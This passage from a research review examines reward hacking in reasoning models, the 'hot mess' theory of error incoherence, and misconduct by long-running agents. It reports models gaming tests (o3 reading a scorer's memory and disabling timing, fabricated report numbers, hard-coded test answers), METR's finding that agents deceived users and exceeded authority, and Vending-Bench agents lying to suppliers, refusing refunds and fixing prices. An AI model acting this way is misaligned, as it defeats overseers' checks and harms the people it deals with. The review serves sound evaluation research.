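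The most useful comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model. Developers trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by RL alone. V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of runs (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was at least 12% in all four kinds of task, while V3's stayed below 1%. In one run, R1-Zero identified that a checker tested only for certain numbers in a report, so it made up the numbers and submitted an empty file in place of a trained model.

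Thaman treats this as strong evidence about the two training recipes, but not as a clean test of RL, because the recipes differ in other ways. The results for other models also show that high ability doesn't require frequent cheating:

| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
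| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Closing off the shortcuts reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while average success barely changed. So the models could do about as well without most of the cheating.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests for the same effect in a wider range of situations, using "specification gaming" as another name for reward hacking. Five of its eight environments did not involve programming. In one, a customer service model had to send every customer a link for rating its performance, and the researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, an email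 assistant could hide a message recommending a rival assistant.

In four pairs of open models, each consisting of a model and a version trained further with RL, the further-trained version had the higher rate of gaming. The relative increases ranged from 32% to 170%, where a 170% increase would take a rate from 10% to 27%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of RL-trained models. Across the pairs, rates rose by an average of 301% in the programming environments and 43% in the others. Developers had trained these models largely on mathematics and programming, so the habit seems to weaken as tasks become less like those in training.

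Part of the increase came from greater ability, since some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder environments to cheat. Allowing more reasoning also raised the gaming rate for all six models tested this way, although for three of them the difference was small enough that it could be chance.

### Do stronger models cheat less?

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) found a more encouraging pattern. Agents were given 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads a data format to the core of an operating system. They could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not tests that combined features. A database, for example, might have visible tests for sorting and for filtering, and a hidden test that did both. The paper defined reward hacking as the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests, so a program that passed 98% of the visible tests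 and 60% of the hidden ones would have a gap of 38 percentage points.

Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, but stronger models had smaller gaps. The gaps grew with the size of the task. In the worst tenth of runs, they rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only around a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more rounds to improve their work didn't reliably close the gap. One agent was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, but produced 2,900 lines that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

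That compiler is clearly a cheat, but an agent that builds working features and can't make them work together may just be a poor programmer. Both count as reward hacking when it is measured by the gap, so the gap should shrink as models improve, even if they remain equally willing to cheat.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) provides direct evidence that failures on hidden tests have mixed causes. The researchers gave agents contest problems in a folder that let them read and edit the tests. They then examined 14 programs that had passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and judged seven to be reward hacks and three to be partial shortcuts. The other four were genuine attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case.

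A later version of *EvilGenie* finds that reward hacking became rarer among Anthropic's reasoning models as they became more capable, but finds no significant trend over time across all developers. Gabor and colleagues warn that the decline may not mean a weaker tendency to cheat. The problems stayed the same while the models got better at solving them, so the models had less reason to cheat on these problems and may still have been cheating on harder ones. Thaman's results fit this explanation, since even the two Claude models that never cheated on the standard tasks sometimes did on the harder versions. Neither increase is significant on its own, but none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder tasks.

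In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered programming tests to contradict the instructions, for instance by requiring a function that detects prime numbers to reject 7. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating. In a set of realistic software tasks, GPT-5 cheated on 76% when the researchers had changed one expected result, and on 54% when they had added a test that contradicted an existing one. More capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

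These rates depend heavily on the alternatives the model is given. On simpler contradictory tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% of the time when told to stop and report any faulty test. On the realistic tasks, letting it hand the problem to a human cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. This suggests that GPT-5 often cheated because it had learned to keep going until the tests passed and had no other way to finish.

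Tests of newer models haven't settled whether greater capability makes cheating more or less common. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined cybersecurity tests in which models had to find a hidden sequence of characters without breaking certain rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend with capability and attributes much of the difference between models to how developers trained them.

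### Cheating on hard tasks

METR has seen some of the highest rates of cheating on difficult research tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, its June 2025 report, states that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%, and o3 cheated in every run of one of those tasks. When asked to write fast code for a graphics processor, o3 searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned it. It also disabled part of the timing system, so the code seemed to run almost instantly.

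The research tasks also let o3 read the whole scoring program, which made loopholes easier to find and may have given o3 the idea of using them, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

The model's behaviour didn't come from misunderstanding the request. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics task matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. A table in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) shows that instructions made little difference on another task. With the original wording, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs. The rate was still 80% when METR asked it not to cheat, and rose to 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended. That rise could easily be chance with so few runs, but the requests clearly didn't solve the problem.

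For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unreleased ones, and to the models' private reasoning. The companies could remove confidential details or withdraw without explanation, so the public account is incomplete. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived users or exceeded their authority to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

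Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites two further METR findings. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a task that involved recreating complex software. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on METR's time-horizon tasks that METR no longer considered the results a robust measure of what the model could do. Reward hacking can therefore distort the measurements of ability that researchers would need to compare reward hacking with ability.

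### Three causes behind one number

These results can be consistent with each other because a model's cheating rate depends on at least three things: how often it can do the task properly, how often it can find an exploit, and how willing its training has made it to use one. If we assume for simplicity that a model considers cheating only when it can't solve a problem, its cheating rate is the product of the first three columns below.

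| | Can't solve | Finds an exploit | Uses the exploit | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 60% | 10% | 50% | 3% |
| Stronger model | 20% | 60% | 50% | 6% |
| Strongest model | 5% | 90% | 50% | About 2% |
| Strongest model, harder tasks | 60% | 90% | 50% | 27% |
| Same tasks, training that rarely rewarded exploits | 60% | 90% | 2% | About 1% |

The cheating rate rises, falls and rises again across the first four rows, even though willingness to cheat is the same in each. *SpecBench* mostly captures the first column, so stronger models look better there. *ImpossibleBench* sets that column to 100%, so skill at finding exploits matters more. On a fixed set of problems like the one in *EvilGenie*, better models fail less often, so their cheating rate can fall even if their willingness to cheat stays the same.

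In Thaman's log task, o3 took a shortcut although a proper solution was available, so exploitation may depend on how much easier the shortcut is than the work. RL also makes models better at their tasks and at finding loopholes, and at the same time more willing to use those loopholes if the checks in training reward it.

If the outcomes answer is right, ability and indifference should rise together, as they did in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' four pairs. But Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better than o3 on Thaman's standard tasks without any detected cheating, which supports the training answer. It's unclear which part of Anthropic's training made the difference, or how well the result holds on harder work, given what METR saw from Opus 4.6. Cheating on a test also shows disregard for what the user wanted, a narrower failing than disregard for everyone else. METR described the cheating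 it saw in 2025 as fairly benign, because the models cheated openly and their programs usually failed in obvious ways.

That openness may not last if developers just punish the cheating they can detect. METR warns that this would also reward a model for cheating in ways a monitor misses, and suggests fixing the faulty check instead. Beigi and colleagues tested a better check by switching their model to accurate scores partway through training. The cheating largely stopped, but the model could still explain how to exploit the old tests when asked. The cheating quickly returned when the researchers brought those tests back.

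## Whether more capable models make more consistent errors

OpenAI's o3 cheated in every run of one of METR's research tasks, so its failures there were consistent. Many other failures of language models look more like accidents. For example, an agent may fix a program on one attempt and break it on the next, even though the task is the same. Inconsistent errors can still do damage, but they are less likely to add up to the steady pursuit of a harmful goal.

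In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher then at Google, argued that common fears about superintelligence rest on the untested assumption that such a system would be far more coherent than any person or organisation. Almost everything it did would serve the same goals. He doubted this because humans seem to be the cleverest animals yet constantly undermine their own plans. His "hot mess theory of intelligence" holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

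### The survey

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea on 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human organisations, which gave 60 entities. Five people, including one of the four who wrote lists, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He asked the coherence group to consider how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. Nobody knew the hypothesis, and nobody ranked both qualities.

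Within each group (living creatures, organisations and machine learning models), the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The rankers largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question about coherence differently. Sohl-Dickstein, who called the survey a pilot, offered another explanation, that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone and only seem less so because people understand fewer of its actions.

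The wording also favours simple things. In the forum discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter notes that a ball rolling downhill is easy to describe as minimising its potential energy. Another suspects a selection effect in the list of organisations, because people list organisations they have heard of, and an organisation can become well known by being clever or well coordinated. Those that are neither rarely make the list, so the two qualities would seem to trade off even if they were unrelated among organisations in general.

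Even a better survey would not show whether an incoherent system is safe. A third commenter rewrites Sohl-Dickstein's argument from the point of view of an amoeba, which might feel safe because humans are so inconsistent, even though humans routinely kill amoebas by cleaning their kitchens. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* presents a hypothetical in which the US Congress, which ranked among the least coherent organisations, has the power to achieve almost anything it wants. The post also quotes the researcher Lauro Langosco, who would rather ask how much influence a system has over its surroundings.

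Sohl-Dickstein anticipated part of this by suggesting that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with an ability of 10 that applies 90% of it has an effective ability of 9, while an agent with an ability of 100 that applies 30% has an effective ability of 30. The less coherent agent achieves more. A system therefore needn't be simple or single-minded to be dangerous, and the survey is weak evidence of how much harm a capable system could do.

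### Splitting an error in two

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with repeated tests of language models. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was one of the authors. They gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how widely single attempts scatter around that average. Error incoherence is then

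error incoherence = variance / error

A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0%. A model whose mistakes cancel out on average scores 100%.

For programming tasks, the researchers scored each automatic test as 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it failed. Suppose three agents each attempt a task with two tests many times:

| Agent | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
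|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes one test and fails the other | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Passes each test half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Passes each test 90% of the time | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

The top two agents fail equally often but in different ways. The bottom agent is by far the best and has the highest error incoherence, because its few failures are mostly due to chance.

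The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For the multiple-choice questions, the team also varied the worked examples in the prompt and based the split on KL divergence. Using squared error instead gave similar results.

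Some safety questions were open-ended, so the researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far apart the lists were. This captures variance but not bias, because no answer counts as the right one.

### Longer reasoning and more varied errors

The clearest result, from Hägele and colleagues, is that every model they tested had higher error incoherence on questions it reasoned about for longer. Incoherence also rose with the number of actions an agent took on SWE-bench. Among the Qwen3 models, the increase with reasoning length was nearly identical at every size, even though the larger models answered more questions correctly.

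Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. A commenter on a later critique calls the result trivial, since harder tasks cause more mistakes and there is no reason to expect more consistent misbehaviour. But harder tasks don't necessarily make errors less consistent. If a harder task lowered the pass rate of the best agent in the table from 90% to 50% on each test, the agent's error incoherence would also fall from 90% to 50%. A hard multiple-choice question could also have one tempting wrong answer that a model picks every time.

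To control for difficulty, the team compared attempts at the same question. They split each model's attempts into those shorter and longer than its median for that question. The longer attempts had much higher error incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but the content of a question could still matter. Suppose a short argument leads to answer B, while the arguments for A, C and D all take many steps. Short attempts will then mostly end at B and long ones will end at a mix of answers, whichever model is answering. The experiment can't separate this effect from a tendency of models to become less consistent as they reason for longer.

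Deliberately allowing more reasoning, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly lowered error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So extra reasoning alone doesn't seem to make a model's answers less consistent. An unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model is already struggling.

Averaging several answers to the same question lowers variance much more. With o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If an answer has a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.10, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error incoherence from 67% to 17%. Developers can therefore remove much of the randomness when a task allows repeated attempts, but an agent can't average away errors in actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

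### The mixed effect of size

Larger models made fewer errors, but whether those errors were more consistent varied with question difficulty and model family. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On the easiest questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors. On the hardest, their errors were equally or less consistent, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while larger Llama 3 models didn't make less consistent errors on the hardest questions.

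Even a clear rise wouldn't mean that larger models behave more erratically. Suppose the split looks like this:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Larger model | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 67% |

The larger model's answers vary half as much as the smaller model's, and its total error is less than a third as large. Its error incoherence is higher only because its bias is reduced by a larger proportion than its variance.

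According to the paper's abstract, larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post, calls this selective because error incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most experiments. For Gemma 3, incoherence fell in four of the five groups of MMLU questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison show a robust rise in incoherence with size.

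That reply is weaker than it sounds. One of the two settings is his 2023 survey, and the other is an experiment with very small networks trained on an artificial problem. The third setting is the only one that measured the errors of real language models, and its results are mixed. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues calls the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence "inconsistent", which fits the evidence better.

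### Networks that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues used the artificial problem to test whether a network learns what to aim for before it learns to get there reliably, which the benchmarks can't test. They trained transformers to imitate a simple optimiser, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

The surface was

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where x is the current position, b is the lowest point, and A is a matrix that sets how steeply the surface rises in each direction. In two dimensions, it would look like a long, narrow valley. The experiment used four dimensions, and the surface curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another.

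1. The optimiser started from 20,000 random positions and took 4,096 small steps from each, always in the steepest downhill direction it could find.
2. The researchers wrote every position and step as a string of digits and signs.
3. They trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict the next step from the current position.
4. Each network then took 2,048 steps by itself from 4,096 new positions, adding every predicted step to its position before predicting the next.

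A small mistake moves the network to a slightly wrong position, where it may make another, so errors can build up. Larger networks followed the optimiser's path for longer and finished closer to the lowest point. The bias and variance in their errors both fell, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

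The experiment provides little evidence that a very capable model would be more likely to make mistakes while pursuing the right goal than to steadily pursue a wrong one. That conclusion would follow if large systems learned goals in the same order, but every example in the training data headed for the same point, so the networks had no wrong goal to learn. The small networks also stalled partway because they could no longer follow the path, not because stopping there was their goal, and the measure counts that lack of skill as bias.

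Variance also means something different in this experiment. It describes how results differed across starting positions, whereas in the language model tests it described how they differed across repeated attempts at the same question. The networks always chose the most likely digit, so running one twice from the same position should give the same result.

A more informative version would include two goals that agree during training and conflict afterwards. For example, every training path could end at a point that is both the lowest and the farthest left. The researchers could then move the lowest point to the right and see whether larger networks went to the wrong place more consistently.

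### What "incoherence" suggests

Much of the criticism is about the word "incoherence". The paper uses it only to describe how a model's errors divide between repeated mistakes and random variation, while most readers would take an incoherent agent to be one that contradicts itself or can't carry out a plan. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Such a model would almost never go wrong and could carry out a long plan extremely well, yet its error incoherence would be nearly 100%.

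Sohl-Dickstein accepts the arithmetic but still finds such a model reassuring. If it ever pursued a goal it wasn't trained for, he expects that goal would vary between copies and from moment to moment, which would make it hard for many copies to work together toward the same harmful end. His hope is reasonable, but it's based on a result about wrong answers, and nobody measured the models' goals.

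One author agreed in the discussion that the original term had confused readers, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", while the later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, who still defends the paper, also apologised for the blog post and called parts of it sloppy. The team revised the post to distinguish the mix of errors from the number of errors.

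*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that AI companies are already working hard to build systems that can reliably solve very difficult problems over long periods. As part of that defence, Sohl-Dickstein responds that companies are trying to reduce the total number of errors, and are not really trying to change whether the remaining ones are random or consistent. An agent can therefore complete longer and longer tasks while a growing share of its failures are random.

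The paper also has a theoretical argument for expecting random failures. A language model's output at each step affects what it does next, and only a tiny fraction of all such systems steadily pursue a fixed goal. Critics reply that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, which language models do easily because developers train them to. Sohl-Dickstein agrees, and says his point is that developers have to work to produce every such property. Since developers do train agents hard to finish tasks, we can't tell from the argument which property will develop first.

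### Answers and goals

Researchers can measure bias and variance on benchmarks because the questions have right answers. But a multiple-choice question about chemistry gives a model almost no opportunity to pursue a goal of its own, so a model that always picks the wrong compound has probably misunderstood some chemistry.

The safety questions are more relevant to goals, but they ask models to describe themselves. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on nearly every attempt. Hägele and colleagues picked this example because its variance was among the highest. The switching suggests that the model had no settled answer, though its behavior could be more consistent if someone actually tried to disconnect it.

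A scheming model, which behaves well in tests so that it can pursue other aims later, is an even harder case. Sohl-Dickstein says the framework covers it because such a model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which counts as bias. That is true once the model acts on those aims, but during the tests its only visible errors might be ordinary slips, so its error incoherence would look reassuringly high.

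A commenter who defends the paper makes the best case for its relevance. Many AI safety researchers expect general skill to carry over to new situations better than good goals do. If they are right, a capable model in an unfamiliar situation should competently pursue the wrong goal, and its errors should be consistent. Inconsistent errors would therefore count against that view. The commenter considers the evidence extremely weak, which seems right for tasks that give a model no other goal to pursue.

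Failures that look random can also have different causes. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* distinguishes between a model that loses track of an earlier warning, one that never checks for danger, and one that understands the danger and goes ahead. Suppose an agent wipes a customer database in four runs out of ten. Researchers could repeat the warning just before the decision, or prompt the agent to ask for more information. If it still wiped the database, its values would be a more likely cause than its memory. The post predicts that lost warnings account for most of the rise with length, but nobody has run these tests on the paper's data.

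### Other kinds of consistency

Different measures can describe the same improvement in opposite ways. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks and scored the consistency of their results as

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. If an agent improves from 50% to 90%, its consistency rises from 0 to 0.64. Its error incoherence on the same pass-or-fail task also rises, from 50% to 90%. The agent has become more predictable overall, while the failures that remain are more surprising.

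Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years on two sets of tasks. They also measured whether agents could handle reworded instructions and could predict their own failures. Reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. This finding supports the narrower claim that greater ability doesn't automatically make behaviour steady, and it doesn't rely on a ratio, with its odd properties.

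A model can have consistent preferences even when its work is inconsistent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models had more coherent preferences. They were more decisive and less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a utility function of the kind that coherence theorems describe predicted their choices better.

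Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested those preferences more strictly. They took 100 statements from the earlier research and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A statement about a medical treatment, for instance, might range from slight relief to a full cure. They then compared each version with 30 unrelated statements. A model with coherent values should choose the treatment at least as often each time it improves, and a single drop in how often it does so across the seven versions counts as a failure.

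| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best in both columns, so coherence didn't simply increase with size. Reasoning helped all three models, and the smallest did better with reasoning than either larger model did without it. This doesn't contradict the result about long reasoning in *The Hot Mess of AI*, where the strongest effect came from attempts that happened to run long. Ajayi and colleagues instead compared models with reasoning switched on and off.

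Developers can also train for consistency directly, for example by rewarding a model for giving the same answer when only an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes this as a growing pressure toward coherence. A trend measured across model sizes could therefore change quickly once developers decide that random failures are losing them customers.

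### What survives the criticism

The correlation between longer work and more varied errors has held up best. It appeared in several model families and on different kinds of tasks, although its cause is unsettled and the models are now more than a year old. The evidence on size supports only a modest claim, that larger models don't reliably make more consistent errors. This still counts against the assumption that a system becomes single-minded just by becoming more capable. It doesn't support the rigidity answer, because the larger models were more accurate whether or not their errors were more consistent.

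The paper's own theory leaves room for the trend to reverse. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what its designers intended. They believe their benchmarks had no meaningful gap of the second kind. When rewards are faulty, they worry that this gap will dominate as models improve, because better training removes the other errors and leaves it in place. Here is an invented example in which the faulty reward always adds 0.2 to the bias:

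| | Bias from imperfect learning | Bias from the faulty reward | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 29% |
| Stronger model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 64% |
| Strongest model | 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20% |

The strongest model makes few errors, and most come from doing exactly what its training rewarded. Reward hacking is an error of this kind, which is why Hägele and colleagues think their results make reward hacking a higher priority. Researchers who tested only the weak and stronger models would instead conclude that errors become more random with ability.

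Their method could test the idea directly. Researchers could give models of several sizes programming tasks with a known loophole, run each task 30 times, score the programs with accurate hidden tests, and calculate how much of the squared bias came from programs that used the loophole. If that amount grew with ability while other errors shrank, the most capable models would be making the most consistent errors. If it shrank along with the other errors, or depended mainly on whether earlier training had rewarded loopholes, the developers' choice of rewards would matter more than the models' ability.

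## Persistence and rule-breaking in long-running agents

Most of these experiments ended with a single answer or program. An agent that works for days has many more chances to lose track of its goal or to break a rule while pursuing it. Earlier language model agents tended to lose track of their goals, but the most worrying reports of 2026 are about agents that kept pursuing theirs.

### From drifting to persisting

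Arike and colleagues found in 2025 that share-trading agents drifted more from their goal when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure toward another goal. They also studied a second cause of drift, in which an agent spends so long on a step toward its goal that it starts to treat the step as the goal. For example, an agent that has to raise money before it can buy shares in green companies might just keep raising money.

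Drift made agents less useful, but it also limited the harm they could do. An agent can't sustain a long deception if it forgets about it halfway through. Menon and colleagues note that risks from deception and manipulation have been lower because agents couldn't pursue a goal steadily over long tasks. This protection is weakening as newer models drift less.

### A simulated year in business

The Vending-Bench 2 test measures persistence over a much longer job. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It also pays a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if it misses the fee more than ten days in a row. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a model writes 60 to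 100 million tokens on average.

Some suppliers overcharge or switch the terms of a deal, and even reliable ones can go out of business. Unhappy customers demand refunds. Under the instructions, the model's primary goal is to maximise its profits and bank balance, and it will be "judged solely" on the balance at the end. BusinessDay reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was told more bluntly to do whatever it takes to maximise the balance. The single objective therefore comes from the test, and the refunds and negotiations give a model chances to disregard other people's interests.

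In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. The balances below are all from the solo version, but the conduct described is from both.

| Model | Average solo balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
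| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Formed cartels, lied about paying refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Formed cartels, lied about paying refunds |
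| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, never accepted a cartel |
| Claude Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Started cartels, lied to a supplier |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Joined fewer cartels, no deception found |

Each balance is an average of five or six runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* takes its results from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so it is not an independent check on them.

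When it came out, Opus 4.6 finished the solo version with $8,018, well ahead of Gemini 3 ($5,478) and GPT-5.2 ($3,591). The solo version has no competitors, so price-fixing can't have raised any of these balances, although news reports often mentioned Opus 4.6's score and its price-fixing together. Lying about refunds could have helped it reach $8,018.

Reports about Opus 5 contain a similar mistake. Vending Times (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* both attribute its $11,182 balance to the competitive test, but it came from the solo test. The balance was a record at the time, though it beat Opus 4.7's by only $245, less than either of the margins Andon Labs gives for the two scores ($2,094 and $1,181). TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won the July 2026 Arena round with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi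 K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

In that round, all three agents were paying $1.50 for a bottle of water, and Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight (Сизов, 2026, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*). When Opus 5 matched the price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a fine or disqualification. Management replied to every complaint that it might or might not act, and it never did.

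### Did good behaviour cost Opus 4.8 its profits?

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, as better aligned but worse at the job. The testers found none of the deception they had seen in other recent Claude models, and Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels, but it earned much less. Restraint seems to have made this agent weaker.

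Most of Opus 4.8's losses had little to do with restraint, though. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it spent more than $9,000 on an overpriced "membership". It also often left its machine mostly empty, rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run, and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes.

Negotiation is harder to judge, because Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. If a drink sells for $2, for example, buying it for $0.60 instead of $1.20 raises the profit from $0.80 to $1.40. Part of the price gap could come from a difference in honesty, since false claims about rival offers can lower a supplier's price. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it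 paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the false price.

But an agent doesn't need to lie to do well. GPT-6 Astra has the highest solo score of any model in the table, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so honest memory errors don't count. The best models get good prices by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers.

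Andon Labs also ran Opus 4.8 with less reasoning, and it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At the highest setting, it had used about five times as many reasoning tokens. A model can hold only so much text at once, and when it reaches that limit, the software condenses the earlier text. Opus 4.8 reached the limit more than twice as often at the highest setting, and Andon Labs suspects that it lost details each time. Memory had a similarly large effect on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores. If restraint had been the main problem, reducing Opus 4.8's reasoning shouldn't have helped so much, unless it also made the model less scrupulous.

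It's also unclear how much of the good behaviour came from principle. When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, it usually cited the risk of punishment, and in one case it called collusion "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had cited ethics and integrity. An agent that behaves well only to avoid a penalty may stop once it decides nobody is checking.

### More misconduct and less money

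Claude Fable 5, released in June, did worse in both respects. It earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning level. In the Arena it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, even though it was the only one of the three to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, but GPT-5.5 never did.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports that in the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Even allowing for the extra emails, it wrote about coordinating prices at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate.

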